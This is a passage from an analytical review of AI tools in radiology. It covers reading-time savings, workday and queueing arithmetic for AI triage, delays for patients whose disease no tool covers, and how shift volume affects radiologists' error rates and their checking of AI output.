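A radiologist who already reads quickly presumably has little time left to save, and an experiment with breast ultrasound offers some support for this. In *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026), six radiologists read 258 cases without AI and then, two weeks later, with it. The table lists the radiologists from slowest to fastest without AI.

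| Years of experience | Median without AI | Median with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 9.0 s | 3.0 s |
| 14 | 5.7 s | 5.2 s (not significant) |
| 38 | 3.6 s | 2.7 s |
| 1 | 3.0 s | 2.4 s |
| 1 | 2.6 s | 2.0 s |
| 1 | 2.1 s | 2.2 s (not significant) |

The fastest radiologist saved no time, but the second slowest had no statistically detectable saving either. Only the slowest saved more than a second per case. Kwon and colleagues report that the overall median fell from 6 to 3 seconds. This is hard to reconcile with the table, because five of the six radiologists had medians below 6 seconds even without AI.

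Some of the gain may also come from practice, since everyone read the cases without AI first. The radiologists read stored images, half of them showing cancer, and did not scan patients or write reports. Employees of the software's maker took part in the research.

Results were also mixed among mammography trainees and specialists in Singapore. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, AI saved senior residents, the fastest group, 8.1 seconds per mammogram from an average of 58.2. It saved junior residents 19.7 seconds from 70.0, and consultants, the slowest group, 10.4 from 81.0. Senior residents saved the fewest seconds, but consultants saved a slightly smaller percentage of their time (13% compared with 14%). The time AI saves probably depends on what readers do with its output as well as on how fast they were before. AI also saved more time on mammograms without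 cancer (18 seconds) than on those with it (11 seconds).

### Why two large reviews disagree

Two 2024 reviews seem to contradict each other. *Impact of human and artificial intelligence collaboration on workload reduction* (Chen, Wang and colleagues) reviewed 36 studies and found that AI reduced reading time by 27% when clinicians used it while reading. *Effects of artificial intelligence implementation on efficiency in medical imaging* (Wenderott, Krups and colleagues) found no significant change.

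Part of the explanation is probably where the researchers took their measurements. Wenderott and colleagues accepted only studies of AI in real clinical work. Chen and colleagues' abstract mentions no such restriction, so their total may include laboratory experiments, where radiologists work without interruption and often do not have to write full reports. Shin and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI cut the reading time for chest X-rays from 24 to 12 seconds. In the health check-up study, which followed radiologists at work, AI made the same task slower.

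The lack of a significant effect is also only weak evidence that AI doesn't change reading time. Wenderott and colleagues could combine only four studies of reading time for CT scans. Reading time fell by an average of 0.6 standard deviations, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a reduction of 2.0 to an increase of 0.8, which is compatible with a large saving, no saving or a considerable slowdown.

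Individual studies differ this much. Wenderott and colleagues list a study by Yacoub and colleagues in which three radiologists timed themselves reading 390 chest CT scans. The scans read with AI took 22% less time (5 minutes 28 seconds compared with 7 minutes 1 second). In another study, from Denmark, trainees took 18% longer with AI, although that difference could be due to chance.

Counting studies gives a more favorable answer. Of the 33 studies in Wenderott and colleagues' review that measured time, 22 reported a reduction, and 13 of those reductions were statistically significant. *Facilitators and Barriers to Implementing AI in Routine Medical Imaging* (2025) reports a similar count, with efficiency better in 22 of 31 studies, unchanged in 7 and worse in 2. But counting gives a small saving in a weak study the same weight as a large saving in a strong one, and researchers may be less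 likely to publish disappointing results. More than half of the 48 studies that Wenderott and colleagues reviewed had actual or possible conflicts of interest, and 17 did not explain how they measured time.

Hospitals planning their staffing seem safer assuming a time saving of about 15% on suitable cases than 27% on all cases. Both large projects in live practice, at Erasmus and in the US hospitals, had savings near 15%. Only three of Wenderott and colleagues' 48 studies calculated how the time savings affected workload.

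### From one task to a whole day

A percentage saved on one task is a smaller percentage of the working day. If a task takes up a share *s* of the day and AI cuts the time it takes by a fraction *f*, then

**share of the day saved = s × f**

*The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce* (Langlotz, 2025) reports that performing and interpreting imaging studies takes 66.7% of a radiologist's day. This is an average from two small observational studies, mostly in academic hospitals. In the UK, the Royal College of Radiologists estimated 48% for reporting. Choosing how to carry out each scan, such as whether to inject a contrast dye, takes another 5.5% in Langlotz's figures. In *Efficacy of Fine-Tuned Large Language Model in CT Protocol Assignment*, a language model made one radiologist 12% faster at this task.

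| Task | Share of the day (s) | Time saved on the task (f) | Share of the day saved (s × f) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, with Langlotz's share and the US saving on X-ray reports | 66.7% | 15.5% | 10.3% |
| Reading, with the UK share and the Erasmus saving | 48% | 14.6% | 7.0% |
| Choosing how to carry out scans | 5.5% | 12% | 0.7% |

The first two rows are based on the generous assumption that AI speeds up every kind of scan as much as it did the kind the researchers tested. Even so, the gain is about 34 to 50 minutes in an eight-hour day. For choosing how to carry out scans, the gain is about three minutes.

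Because *f* cannot exceed 100%, the saving cannot exceed *s*. This is why halving screen reading in Norway would have what Hovda and colleagues call a low to moderate effect on radiologists' total workload. The saving is even smaller in breast ultrasound. Kwon and colleagues note that an examination usually takes 10 to 15 minutes, including scanning and reporting, so saving three seconds on looking at the images shortens it by less than 1%.

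The mix of cases within a task limits time savings in the same way. In PRAIM's AI group, the software tagged 59% of mammograms as normal, and radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on each of these and 67 seconds on each of the others. The mammograms tagged as normal therefore took up only about 46% of the reading time, so a tool that sped up only those readings could save at most that share.

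### The minimum time for a check

The time AI can save on each case is also limited by *verification time*, the minimum time a clinician needs to check an AI result responsibly. If a read takes six minutes without AI and a responsible check takes four, AI can save at most two minutes. Better software can bring the actual time closer to four minutes, but going below that would mean checking less carefully than the case requires.

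Verification time probably varies a lot. A clear chest X-ray with a short draft report should take less time than a scan with five marked spots that the radiologist has to find and judge. Software could reduce verification time by raising fewer false alarms or by showing exactly what each finding is based on. But a clinician responsible for the whole scan, not just the marked spots, still has to look at all of it.

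None of these studies measured how long radiologists need to verify an AI draft. Radiologists spent about 160 seconds on each X-ray report with a draft, but some may have checked more than necessary and others less. To find the minimum, researchers could plant known errors in AI drafts and see how fast radiologists can work before they start to miss them. Until someone does this, hospitals cannot tell whether radiologists who read faster are checking more efficiently or less carefully.

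### A day with 288 minutes for reading

Suppose a radiologist can spend 60% of an eight-hour day, or 288 minutes, reading cases. This share is between the UK's and Langlotz's. At 6 minutes per case, 48 cases fill the time. If AI saves 22% of the time per case, as it did for Yacoub and colleagues, each case takes 4.68 minutes and 61 cases fit. The table shows what happens as more cases arrive each day.

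| Cases arriving | Cases finished without AI | Cases finished with AI | Minutes saved on those cases | Reading minutes left over with AI | Cases left unread with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 24 | 24 | 32 | 176 | 0 |
| 48 | 48 | 48 | 63 | 63 | 0 |
| 61 | 48 | 61 | 81 | 3 | 0 |
| 75 | 48 | 61 | 81 | 3 | 14 |

Up to 48 cases a day, the radiologist can use the saved time for meetings, teaching or a longer look at difficult scans. Between 48 and 61, the total saving keeps growing, but the radiologist uses it on cases that would otherwise have gone unread. Beyond 61, the radiologist has no time to read more, so both the number of finished cases and the total time saved stop growing. The saving per case stays at 1.32 minutes throughout.

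In general, if *R* is the reading time available in a day and *t* is the time per case without AI, then

**most cases per day = R / (t × (1 − f))**

**most minutes saved per day = R × f / (1 − f)**

With R = 288 and f = 0.22, the second formula gives 81 minutes. If a responsible check takes *v* minutes, there is also a limit of R / v cases a day, which no software can raise. With v = 4, the limit is 72 cases.

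If 75 cases arrive every day, the department can let 14 of them wait, which makes a backlog of 70 by the end of a five-day week. Or the radiologist can finish all 75 by spending 3.84 minutes on each, which is about 50 seconds less than before and less than the four minutes a responsible check takes in this example. The department can also mix the two, but it cannot avoid both without more reading time or fewer cases that need a human read.

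The example is also too optimistic because extra cases add other work besides reading. Radiologists decide how scans are done, answer questions about them and phone other doctors with urgent results. In Langlotz's figures, this work takes about 17% of the day, or 83 minutes. If it grows in proportion to the number of cases, each case needs about 1.7 more minutes, and the radiologist can finish 57 cases instead of 61. The 22% saving then raises the daily total by 19% instead of 27%.

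Six minutes per case is only an illustration. In *Reading Times of Common Musculoskeletal MRI Examinations*, 144 radiologists gave a median of 8 minutes for a knee MRI, while an earlier estimate from Australia and New Zealand was 16 minutes. In the same 288 minutes, a radiologist could read 36 knee MRIs at the first rate and 18 at the second. The paper also cites a brain imaging survey in which the median answer was that a radiologist can safely read 32 CT or MRI scans in a full day. A 22% saving would raise that to 41 if the safe number depends only on time, which it may not, because tiredness also matters.

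This plateau is an inference from arithmetic. A PubMed search found no study that plots time saved against the number of cases a radiologist reads in a day, and nobody seems to have established a threshold above which savings stop growing. Savings might level off at a lower or higher volume than in the example. Busy radiologists might ignore AI marks to keep up, or rely on them more, and either would change the time saved per case. Hospitals could test this fairly cheaply by switching the AI on and off on random days and comparing the time saved on quiet and busy days, since their computer systems already record when radiologists open and sign each case.

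The inference is weaker still for intensive care, because none of these studies timed doctors or nurses there as they checked an AI warning. The reasoning about *s* and *f* should apply to anyone with a limited working day, but no one can yet give them reliable values for bedside staff.

### A five-year forecast

Langlotz has used the s × f approach to predict how AI will affect US radiologists over five years. He listed the tasks in a radiologist's day, estimated how much each of 15 kinds of AI could change them, and combined the results. His central estimate is a 33% reduction in hours worked, with a range of 14% to 49%.

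Most of the reduction comes from AI that drafts reports and from cases that no human reads. Langlotz assumes that drafting will cut interpretation time by 20%, slightly more than the 15.5% that Huang and colleagues measured for X-rays, because CT and MRI reports are longer and may gain more. The cases that no human reads are half of mammograms, 40% of X-rays and 3% of everything else. Software that detects abnormalities saves only 5% on X-rays and nothing on other scans, because radiologists may lose the time they save on searching to false alarms. AI that looks for extra problems, such as calcium in the heart's arteries on a scan taken for another reason, adds 2% to the time for CT scans and X-rays.

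Langlotz often had to rely on personal judgement because no measurements existed, and describes the result as probably the upper end of what will happen. Not every hospital will buy all these tools. The model also leaves out the time staff will spend monitoring and overseeing the AI.

Despite the 33% saving, Langlotz does not expect radiologists to lose their jobs, because growth in imaging is likely to more than offset it. Offsetting it would take a rise of about 49% in the number of scans over five years, or 8.3% a year. CT and MRI scans in the US have nearly doubled over the past decade, growing about 7% a year, which would use up most but not quite all of the saving. Growth in the UK has been faster at times. *How does artificial intelligence in radiology improve efficiency and health outcomes?* reports that CT scans there rose by 54% and MRI scans by 48% between 2013 and 2018, while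 the radiology workforce grew by only 19%.

The forecast also depends on hospitals letting AI handle some scans alone. If a human still had to read every scan, interpretation time would fall by about 25% under Langlotz's other assumptions. That would save 17% of total hours, and savings on other tasks would add about 6%. The total savings would be roughly 23% instead of 33%, and imaging growth of 5.4% a year would cancel them out within five years.

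## Waiting times and the number of readers on duty

Patients can wait even when a radiologist has enough time to read every scan that arrives in a day, because scans arrive in bursts and some take much longer to read than others. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, predicts how long the waits will be. It models a reading room as a single line of scans served by several radiologists, each of whom takes the next scan from a shared worklist when free.

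### Why waits shoot up when readers are busy

The calculation starts from three numbers: *t*, the average reading time; *g*, the average gap between one arriving scan and the next; and *n*, the number of readers on duty. *Utilisation* is the share of the readers' time that arriving scans take up:

**u = t / (n × g)**

If a scan arrives every 10 minutes and takes 8 minutes to read, a single reader's utilisation is 80%. That leaves 12 minutes an hour for clearing a queue, compared with 6 minutes at 90% utilisation and 3 at 95%. The reader can't save this time for later, so ten idle minutes at two o'clock don't help when five scans arrive at three.

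For one reader, the average time a scan spends in the queue is

**average wait = t × u / (1 − u)**

As u gets close to 1, the formula divides by a number close to zero, so the wait becomes very long. The table uses a read time of 6.15 minutes, the average at a Chicago hospital discussed below.

| Utilisation | Average wait, one reader | Average wait, three readers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 min | 1 min |
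| 80% | 25 min | 7 min |
| 90% | 55 min | 17 min |
| 95% | 117 min | 37 min |
| 98% | 301 min | 99 min |

Scans wait much less when three readers share a worklist than when one reads alone, even if each reader is just as busy. When one is stuck on a difficult case, the next scan can go to either of the others. Waits still rise steeply as utilisation approaches 100%, as they do with one reader, and at 100% or more there is no stable average because the queue keeps growing.

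### The formula for several readers

The three-reader column comes from a formula called Erlang C, after a Danish engineer who studied telephone exchanges. Technion's *Recitation 13*, a set of university course notes, gives it in a form that amounts to four steps:

1. Divide t by g to get b, the average number of readers who are busy at any moment.
2. Calculate X = bⁿ / (n! × (1 − u)), where n! means 1 × 2 × … × n. Then calculate Y = 1 + b + b²/2! + …, stopping at the term with bⁿ⁻¹.
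3. The chance that a new scan finds every reader busy is P = X / (X + Y).
4. The average wait is P × t / (n × (1 − u)).

AI triage splits the worklist into two lines, with flagged scans ahead of all the others. Kella and Yechiali (1985), in *Waiting Times in the Non-Preemptive Priority M/M/C Queue*, worked out the waits for this arrangement. Suppose that readers always finish the scan in hand and that both kinds of scan take equally long. If *h* is the share of reader time that flagged scans take up, then

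**average wait, flagged scans = P × t / (n × (1 − h))**

**average wait, other scans = P × t / (n × (1 − h) × (1 − u))**

The first formula, unlike the second, does not divide by 1 − u, so flagged scans wait only briefly even when the readers are almost fully busy. According to *Introduction to Queueing Theory and Stochastic Teletraffic Models* (2013), an ordinary customer, here an unflagged scan, waits for the job in progress to finish, for everyone already ahead in either line, and for any priority customers who arrive in the meantime.

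Triage changes who waits but adds no reading capacity. In one of Technion's examples, customers wait 14 seconds on average for a single server. If four in every seven get priority, those four wait 7 seconds and the other three wait about 23. The average is still 14 seconds. Lowering it would require a faster server, more servers or fewer customers.

### A test with lung scans in Chicago

*Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* (Thompson, Fergus and colleagues, 2025) compared the theory with real waits. The team, from the FDA and the University of Chicago, studied 11,252 CT scans of patients with a suspected pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs). Partway through the study period (2018 to 2022), the hospital began using software that moves a scan to the front of the worklist when it detects a possible clot.

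During working hours, the average turnaround time for patients who had a clot fell from 68.9 to 46.7 minutes, a difference of 22.2 minutes (95% confidence interval 5.9 to 38.6). On nights, weekends and holidays, it fell from 44.8 to 42.0 minutes, a difference of 2.8 minutes that could easily be due to chance.

The team then tried to predict these savings with QuCAD, an FDA simulation program based on queueing theory. From 527,234 records of radiologists closing cases, they estimated that a new examination of any type arrived every 2.17 minutes in work hours and every 3.19 minutes off-hours. They could measure reading times only for residents (doctors training as radiologists), who took about 12 minutes to read a lung-clot scan and 6.1 minutes to read any other examination. Lung-clot scans were a small part of the worklist, so the overall average was about 6.15 minutes. The main prediction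 assumed three readers on duty.

It is possible to get almost the same answer by hand. In work hours, three readers have a utilisation of 6.15 / (3 × 2.17), or 94%. The remaining steps are:

- b = 6.15 / 2.17 = 2.834
- X = 2.834³ / (6 × 0.0553) = 68.6
- Y = 1 + 2.834 + 2.834²/2 = 7.85
- P = 68.6 / (68.6 + 7.85) = 0.897
- average wait = 0.897 × 6.15 / (3 × 0.0553) = 33.3 minutes

QuCAD assumes that a reader drops the current case as soon as a flagged one arrives. A flagged scan then has almost no wait, which saves nearly all of the 33.3 minutes. The software's reported sensitivity is 90.6%, so the average saving across all patients with clots is about 0.906 × 33.3, or 30 minutes.

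Off-hours, utilisation is only 64%. The average wait is 2.4 minutes even without triage, so there is little to save.

| | Saving by hand | QuCAD's prediction | Observed saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work hours | 30 min | 29.6 min | 22.2 min |
| Off-hours | 2.1 min | 2.1 min | 2.8 min (not significant) |

If readers finish their current case before turning to a flagged one, the savings calculated by hand are slightly smaller, at about 28 and 1.4 minutes.

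The predicted savings match the observed savings well, but this is a weaker test than it looks, because the match depends partly on the team's choice to assume three readers on duty. The records did not show the actual number, and radiologists told the team it was usually three or four. With four, the predicted saving during work hours would have been about 2 minutes, which is outside the confidence interval.

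The theory also predicts the time saved much better than the turnaround time. Its predicted wait of 33 minutes plus a 12-minute read makes 45 minutes, but patients with clots waited 69 minutes for a report before the hospital had AI. Off-hours, the predicted total is about 15 minutes, and the actual total was 45. Something else added 24 to 30 minutes, perhaps interruptions or delays in getting the images onto the worklist.

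Thompson and colleagues discarded 5,327 of their 16,579 scans because staff had entered a finishing time for the scan that was later than the report. They argue that this hardly affects the difference between the two periods, since they treated both the same way. The months with AI also fell largely in the COVID-19 pandemic, which could itself have changed turnaround times.

### Triage helps most where staff are scarce

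The same formulas show what would happen in Chicago with one reader more or fewer:

| | Readers | Utilisation | Average wait without triage | Saving for patients with clots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work hours | 4 | 71% | 2.3 min | 2 min |
| Work hours | 3 | 94% | 33 min | 30 min |
| Work hours | 2 | 142% | keeps growing | no stable value |
| Off-hours | 3 | 64% | 2.4 min | 2 min |
| Off-hours | 2 | 96% | 81 min | 73 min |

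A fourth reader in work hours would remove nearly all of the software's benefit, because there would be hardly any queue to reorder. With one fewer reader off-hours, triage would become very valuable. Thompson and colleagues estimate that it would save nearly an hour if scans arrived slightly less often than they did. In a hand calculation, lengthening the average gap between scans by two seconds cuts the saving from 73 to 56 minutes, which shows how sensitive the result is at 96% utilisation.

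An earlier FDA paper, Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms*, reached the same conclusion for an imaginary clinic with one radiologist and ten-minute reads. Triage saved patients with the target disease a few minutes at 30% utilisation and about 36 minutes at 80%. (In one place the paper gives the second figure as about an hour, but its summary chart and the formula both give 36 minutes.)

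During Chicago's work hours, adding a fourth reader would shorten waits more than adding triage software, even for the patients the software is meant to help. With three readers and triage, patients with clots would wait about 3 minutes on average and everyone else about 33. With four readers and no triage, everyone would wait about 2.3 minutes on average. A hospital might still choose the software because it presumably costs less than a radiologist, but the improvement would be much smaller.

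Triage also can't prevent a growing backlog when too few readers are on duty. The minimum number of readers is the first whole number above t / g, which is three in Chicago's work hours and two off-hours. About 27.6 examinations arrive every hour during work hours, and two readers could finish only 19.5. The backlog would grow by about 8 an hour, reaching about 73 by the end of a nine-hour day.

The AI would still move suspected clots to the front of the worklist, so those patients would get their reports as fast as ever. A hospital that tracked only their turnaround times would miss the shortage of readers. It would do better to track the longest waits on the whole worklist, where a shortage shows up first.

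Differences in utilisation may also explain why hospitals report different results from triage software. Thompson and colleagues list several earlier studies of lung clots. Two found reductions of 7 and 8 minutes that could be due to chance, while another found a significant reduction of 12 minutes. By far the largest reduction was for clots found on scans ordered for other reasons, where the median turnaround fell from 7,772 minutes (more than five days) to 148. These scans have low priority, so the flagged ones skipped a long queue. However, another study of these unexpected clots found no significant change.

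AuntMinnie's *ARRS* (2026) reports on a more recent Yale University study of 484 emergency patients with serious lung clots, which found that average report turnaround was just over an hour both before and after the hospital introduced AI. Reports took about half an hour by day and two hours at night, the opposite of the pattern in Chicago, so hospitals shouldn't assume that triage will help mainly during the day. Patients did equally well on either shift. Michelle Li, who presented the study, took this as a sign that report speed did not limit their recovery, though she expects AI to help more where there are fewer staff.

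Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, studied 117,063 scans for lung clots at a large academic health system. The average time from a doctor's order to a diagnosis stayed at 3.6 hours after the health system introduced AI, even though scan volume grew by 16%. For patients who had a clot, the average rose from 3.2 to 3.6 hours, although triage should shorten it. But these times include the wait before the patient reaches the scanner, so they may be a poor measure of the reading queue.

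### Patients whose disease has no AI tool

In Chicago, triage should hardly delay other patients. With QuCAD's inputs, the software flags about 0.5% of all examinations. For every flagged scan, which waits about 33 minutes less, about 200 others each wait about 10 seconds longer.

The cost is much higher when AI flags a large share of the worklist. Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices*, extended the FDA model to several diseases and several AI tools at once. In their main example, a single radiologist reads brain scans from patients who may have one of three emergencies:

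- a large vessel occlusion, in which a clot blocks a major artery to the brain;
- a subdural haemorrhage, which is bleeding between the brain's outer coverings;
- a subarachnoid haemorrhage, which is bleeding around the brain itself.

The clinic has AI tools for the first two conditions but not for the third, subarachnoid haemorrhage. Patients with a subarachnoid haemorrhage therefore drop behind everyone the AI flags, including those it flags by mistake. Mastrianni and colleagues found that these patients faced significant delays.

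The two-priority formulas give a rough estimate of how triage changes waiting times. With the paper's inputs, including 30-minute reads, the two tools flag about 23% of all scans. At 80% utilisation, the average wait without AI is two hours. If the radiologist interrupts a read whenever a flagged scan arrives, triage shortens the wait by about 100 minutes for patients with either of the other two conditions and lengthens it by 24 minutes for patients with a subarachnoid haemorrhage. If the radiologist finishes the read first, these changes are about 82 and 20 minutes. At 90% utilisation, triage makes patients with a subarachnoid haemorrhage wait at least 50 minutes longer.

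The AI tools' false alarms also affect waiting times. When the model had only the artery tool, setting it to flag more healthy patients eventually delayed patients with a subdural haemorrhage by about 50 minutes and reduced the benefit for patients with blocked arteries. If the AI flagged every scan, the reading order would be the same as with no AI. But some false alarms help patients with a subarachnoid haemorrhage, because the subdural tool checks the kind of scan that shows this condition and sometimes moves one of these patients up by mistake.

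A clinic with several tools can put all their flagged cases in one priority line or put the most urgent disease first. Putting the most urgent disease first saves more time for patients with that disease and less for patients with the other diseases the tools cover. Patients whose disease no tool covers wait about equally long either way. Technion's notes prove a ranking rule that divides the harm from each minute of waiting by the time the case takes, and puts the case with the highest result first. A fairly urgent scan that takes two minutes can therefore go ahead of a more urgent one that takes twenty.

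Mastrianni and colleagues know of no earlier work that estimates these delays, and they could not check their own estimates against hospital data. That check would require a record of every disease on a worklist, when each scan arrived and when a radiologist opened it. The FDA had cleared more than 87 triage tools by the time they wrote, so many hospitals may be causing such delays without knowing how long they are. The one-radiologist example overstates the delays for a large department with more readers and less crowded worklists.

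### Uneven days and tired readers

All these formulas assume that scans arrive at random and at a constant average rate. In Chicago, the gaps between arrivals on any given day closely matched the theory for random arrivals, but the average rate varied from day to day. During work hours, the average gap was between 1.59 and 2.72 minutes on about two-thirds of days. Three readers can keep up only if it is longer than 2.05 minutes. If the daily averages follow a bell curve, as Thompson and colleagues assumed when they described them, three readers would fall behind on roughly two days in five.

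A utilisation of 94% is therefore an average over days when readers keep up easily and days when they cannot keep up. Demand also changes within the day. *Coping with Time-Varying Demand When Setting Staffing Requirements for a Service System* (Green, Kolesar and Whitt, 2006) adapts standard queueing theory, which describes a system's long-run behaviour under constant conditions, to demand that rises and falls predictably over the day. At 94% utilisation, a queue takes longer than a nine-hour working day to settle at its long-run average, so the 33-minute wait is a better guide to how crowded the worklist is than to the wait on a particular day.

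The FDA models also assume that AI does not change how fast radiologists read. A change in reading speed can affect waits more than triage does. If AI shortened every read by 15%, about the reduction that two large hospital projects measured on suitable cases, utilisation in Chicago's work hours would fall from 94% to 80%. The average wait for all patients, not just flagged ones, would drop from 33 minutes to about 6.

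Slower reading does the opposite. Here is what happens to three readers in Chicago's work hours if each read takes slightly longer:

| Change in reading time | Utilisation | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | 33 min |
| 1 second longer | 94.7% | 35 min |
| 5% longer (18 seconds) | 99.2% | over 4 hours |
| 6% longer (22 seconds) | just over 100% | keeps growing |

Off-hours, the same 6% would add less than a minute to the average wait. So a few seconds spent dismissing a false alarm on each scan could be harmless in a quiet department but cause serious delays in a crowded one.

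In the models, reading speed does not depend on queue length either. Real readers may slow down as they tire. *The snowball effect of customer slowdown in critical many-server systems* (2015) calls this operator slowdown and describes it as common in large service systems such as call centres. The paper distinguishes it from customer slowdown, in which customers need more service because they have waited a long time. An example in radiology might be a late report that leads to phone calls from the ward, which then delay the next scan as well.

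With both kinds of slowdown, a longer queue slows the work, which makes the queue longer still. Dong, Feldman and Yom-Tov (2015), in *Service systems with slowdowns*, studied this effect in systems with many servers. If staff slow down only a little under load, the usual staffing rule still works after an adjustment. If they slow down a lot, the system switches at random between running well and running badly, even with the same staff and average demand. Dong and colleagues propose limiting how much work enters the system, which is hard to do in a hospital that has to scan every emergency patient.

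Their results come from mathematics rather than data from radiology departments, and the Chicago study did not examine whether residents slowed down on busy days. Until a hospital has measured whether its own readers slow down, planning for utilisation well below 94% would be sensible. At 80% utilisation, three readers in Chicago could take 6% longer on every scan and the average wait would still be only about 10 minutes.

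## What heavy workload does to the quality of human checking

A queueing formula treats a scan as finished once a radiologist has read it, no matter how carefully. But oversight of AI also depends on whether the radiologist would notice a wrong result, and an overloaded radiologist may stop noticing errors even while reports still come out on time.

The number of AI errors that reach patients can be written as

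**errors that get through = N × e × (1 − c)**

Here N is the number of cases, e is the share that the AI gets wrong, and c is the share of those errors that the clinician corrects. In a hypothetical example, an AI program is wrong on 5% of scans. If a radiologist reads 100 scans and corrects 80% of the errors, one error gets through. If the number of scans doubles and the radiologist corrects only 60% of the errors, four get through.

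Nobody seems to have measured how c changes with daily volume. Researchers have counted radiologists' mistakes on busy shifts and tested how often people accept wrong advice from AI, but mostly in separate studies.

### Errors on busy shifts

The most detailed figures on volume come from neuroradiology, the imaging of the brain and spine. Ivanovic, Broadhead and colleagues (2024), in *Shift Volume Directly Impacts Neuroradiology Error Rate*, searched quality records from 2014 to 2020 at a large US academic hospital. They found 643 errors, 92% of them clinically significant, and calculated the error rate for shifts of different sizes. They grouped the shifts in several ways, two of which appear here:

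| CT and MRI scans read in the shift | Errors found per 1,000 scans |
|---|---|
| **Three groups** | |
| 19 or fewer | 1.34 |
| 20 to 28 | 1.88 |
| 29 or more | 2.60 |
| **Four groups** | |
| 24 or fewer | 1.59 |
| 25 to 66 | 2.44 |
| 67 to 90 | 3.03 |
| 91 or more | 2.07 |

The error rate on shifts of 67 to 90 scans was 2.26 times the rate on shifts of 19 or fewer, which is 126% higher, although the paper gives the increase as 226%. The rate was lower on shifts of more than 90 scans, but there were few of these shifts, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

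Ivanovic and colleagues recommend a limit of 19 to 26 scans per shift. They estimate that a limit of 19 could reduce errors by 57%, but a fall from the overall rate of 2.36 to 1.34 is a reduction of 43%. Even the 43% holds only if volume caused the whole difference. The researchers did not adjust for shift length, which ranged from 6 to 12 hours, or for scan complexity. Busy shifts may well include more simple scans, in which case the true effect of volume could be larger than it appears. The researchers also chose the cut-offs that separated the groups most clearly, so 19 and 26 are not natural thresholds between safe and unsafe work.

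A limit this low would need a lot more staff, because reading 1,000 scans takes about 26 shifts at 38 scans each and about 53 at 19 each. On the hospital's figures, the roughly 26 extra shifts would prevent only 1.3 recorded errors. But the records miss most errors. Ivanovic and colleagues cite published major error rates of 2% to 6%, roughly 8 to 25 times the rate they found. If the unrecorded errors follow the same pattern, the extra shifts would prevent many more errors.

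Rushing may not be the main reason for errors on busy shifts. An earlier study by the same group, reported by Radiology Business, compared 564 scans that radiologists had misread with 1,019 that they had not. Errors were more common on high-volume shifts and at weekends. They were also more common on scans that had taken longer to read, probably because difficult scans take more time and are easier to get wrong. A hospital that searches its logs for short reading times to find careless checks could therefore miss many of the scans most likely to have been misread.

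### Long shifts and nights

Tiredness seems to matter most at the end of long shifts. According to *Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging*, radiologists' errors happened about nine hours into a shift on average and peaked between 10 and 12 hours.

The effect of working at night is smaller and less consistent. The same review gives rates of major discrepancies, which are serious disagreements between a first report and a later review. For MRI and CT scans of blood vessels, the rate was 0.15% by day, 0.20% in the evening and 0.23% overnight. For X-rays, ultrasound and other CT scans, it was 0.13% by day and 0.14% overnight. For every 10,000 scans moved from day to night, there would be about eight more major discrepancies in the first group and one more in the second.

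*Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists* found no harm from night work. Reviewers corrected 25.1% of the emergency reports that 14 junior radiologists wrote during the day and 21.9% of those they wrote at night, a difference that could be due to chance. Ten of the 14 had fewer corrections at night.

Error rates differ so much between studies mainly because researchers count different things. In *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call*, consultants disagreed with 14.5% of 993 overnight reports, but only 1.8% of the reports had a major discrepancy, a little under one per night shift. Comparing day and night error rates within one hospital is informative, but comparisons between hospitals usually aren't.

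### The case against fixed limits

Professional bodies have set different limits. Ivanovic and colleagues note that the UK's Royal College of Radiologists recommended in 2012 that radiologists read up to six CT or MRI scans an hour, or two if they are complex. Japan's radiology college recommended up to four an hour in 2022, and the American College of Radiology has no official limit. Over a nine-hour shift, the Japanese limit would allow 36 scans, well above the 19 to 26 that Ivanovic and colleagues want.

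Opponents of mandatory limits agree that accuracy must suffer at some speed, but they argue that nobody knows what that speed is. One reason is that the time a radiologist needs varies greatly between images. In laboratory experiments, radiologists noticed obvious cancers on chest X-rays within a quarter of a second but missed some subtle ones even with unlimited time. They sometimes did as well in four seconds as with unlimited time. Those experiments did not involve writing a report or caring for a real patient, so they cannot establish a safe minimum reading time for clinical work.

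A minimum time per image would also make ordinary practice look negligent. A radiologist with a typical US private-practice workload reads the equivalent of about 34 abdominal CT scans a day. At an average of 679 images per scan, a seven-hour working day leaves 1.1 seconds per image without interruptions, or 0.86 seconds if calls, meetings and breaks take up 90 minutes. In a 2020 malpractice case, a lawyer argued that a radiologist who missed bleeding around the brain had spent only half a second on each image. But radiologists scroll through images as a moving stack and often skip duplicate sets, so the average time per image is a poor measure of how thoroughly they looked.

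The studies that link speed to error have weaknesses too. Hanna and colleagues found that shifts with errors averaged 13 examinations an hour, compared with 11 on shifts without errors. But a busier shift is more likely to include an error even if the radiologist reads every scan equally well. Ivanovic and colleagues avoided this problem by counting errors per scan. Sokolovskaya and colleagues asked five radiologists to read at twice their usual speed. The radiologists' average number of major misses in 12 examinations rose from 1.2 to 3.2, though one of the five missed fewer at the higher speed. *The ins and outs of errors in oncology imaging* cites a much smaller estimate, in which doubling the reading rate increases missed findings by 25%.

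Patel and colleagues found that most of 32 newly trained radiologists made more errors at night, but 10 made fewer. A single workload limit would restrict some fast, accurate readers and still be too high for others.

Opponents add that slowing everyone down could do harm. When Wolfe and colleagues forced people to search more slowly for rare targets in non-medical images, the error rate did not improve. In another experiment, the findings that trainees added late in their search were more often false than true. If the number of scans stays the same, slower reading also means longer working days or a longer queue. In the Chicago reading room described earlier, adding just 6% to the time for each read would make the daytime backlog grow indefinitely.

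The history of working-hour limits for US trainee doctors somewhat supports this view. The doctor behind New York's 80-hour week later admitted he had worked out the number informally at home. Trainees slept better under such limits, but a meta-analysis found no uniform benefit for patients.

These are good arguments against a single national limit, but they are less convincing against having a limit at all, because not knowing where accuracy starts to fall does not make an unlimited workload safe. A hospital could measure its own error rate at different volumes, as Ivanovic and colleagues recommend, and adjust staffing if the rate rises.

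### Two hundred mammograms without a break

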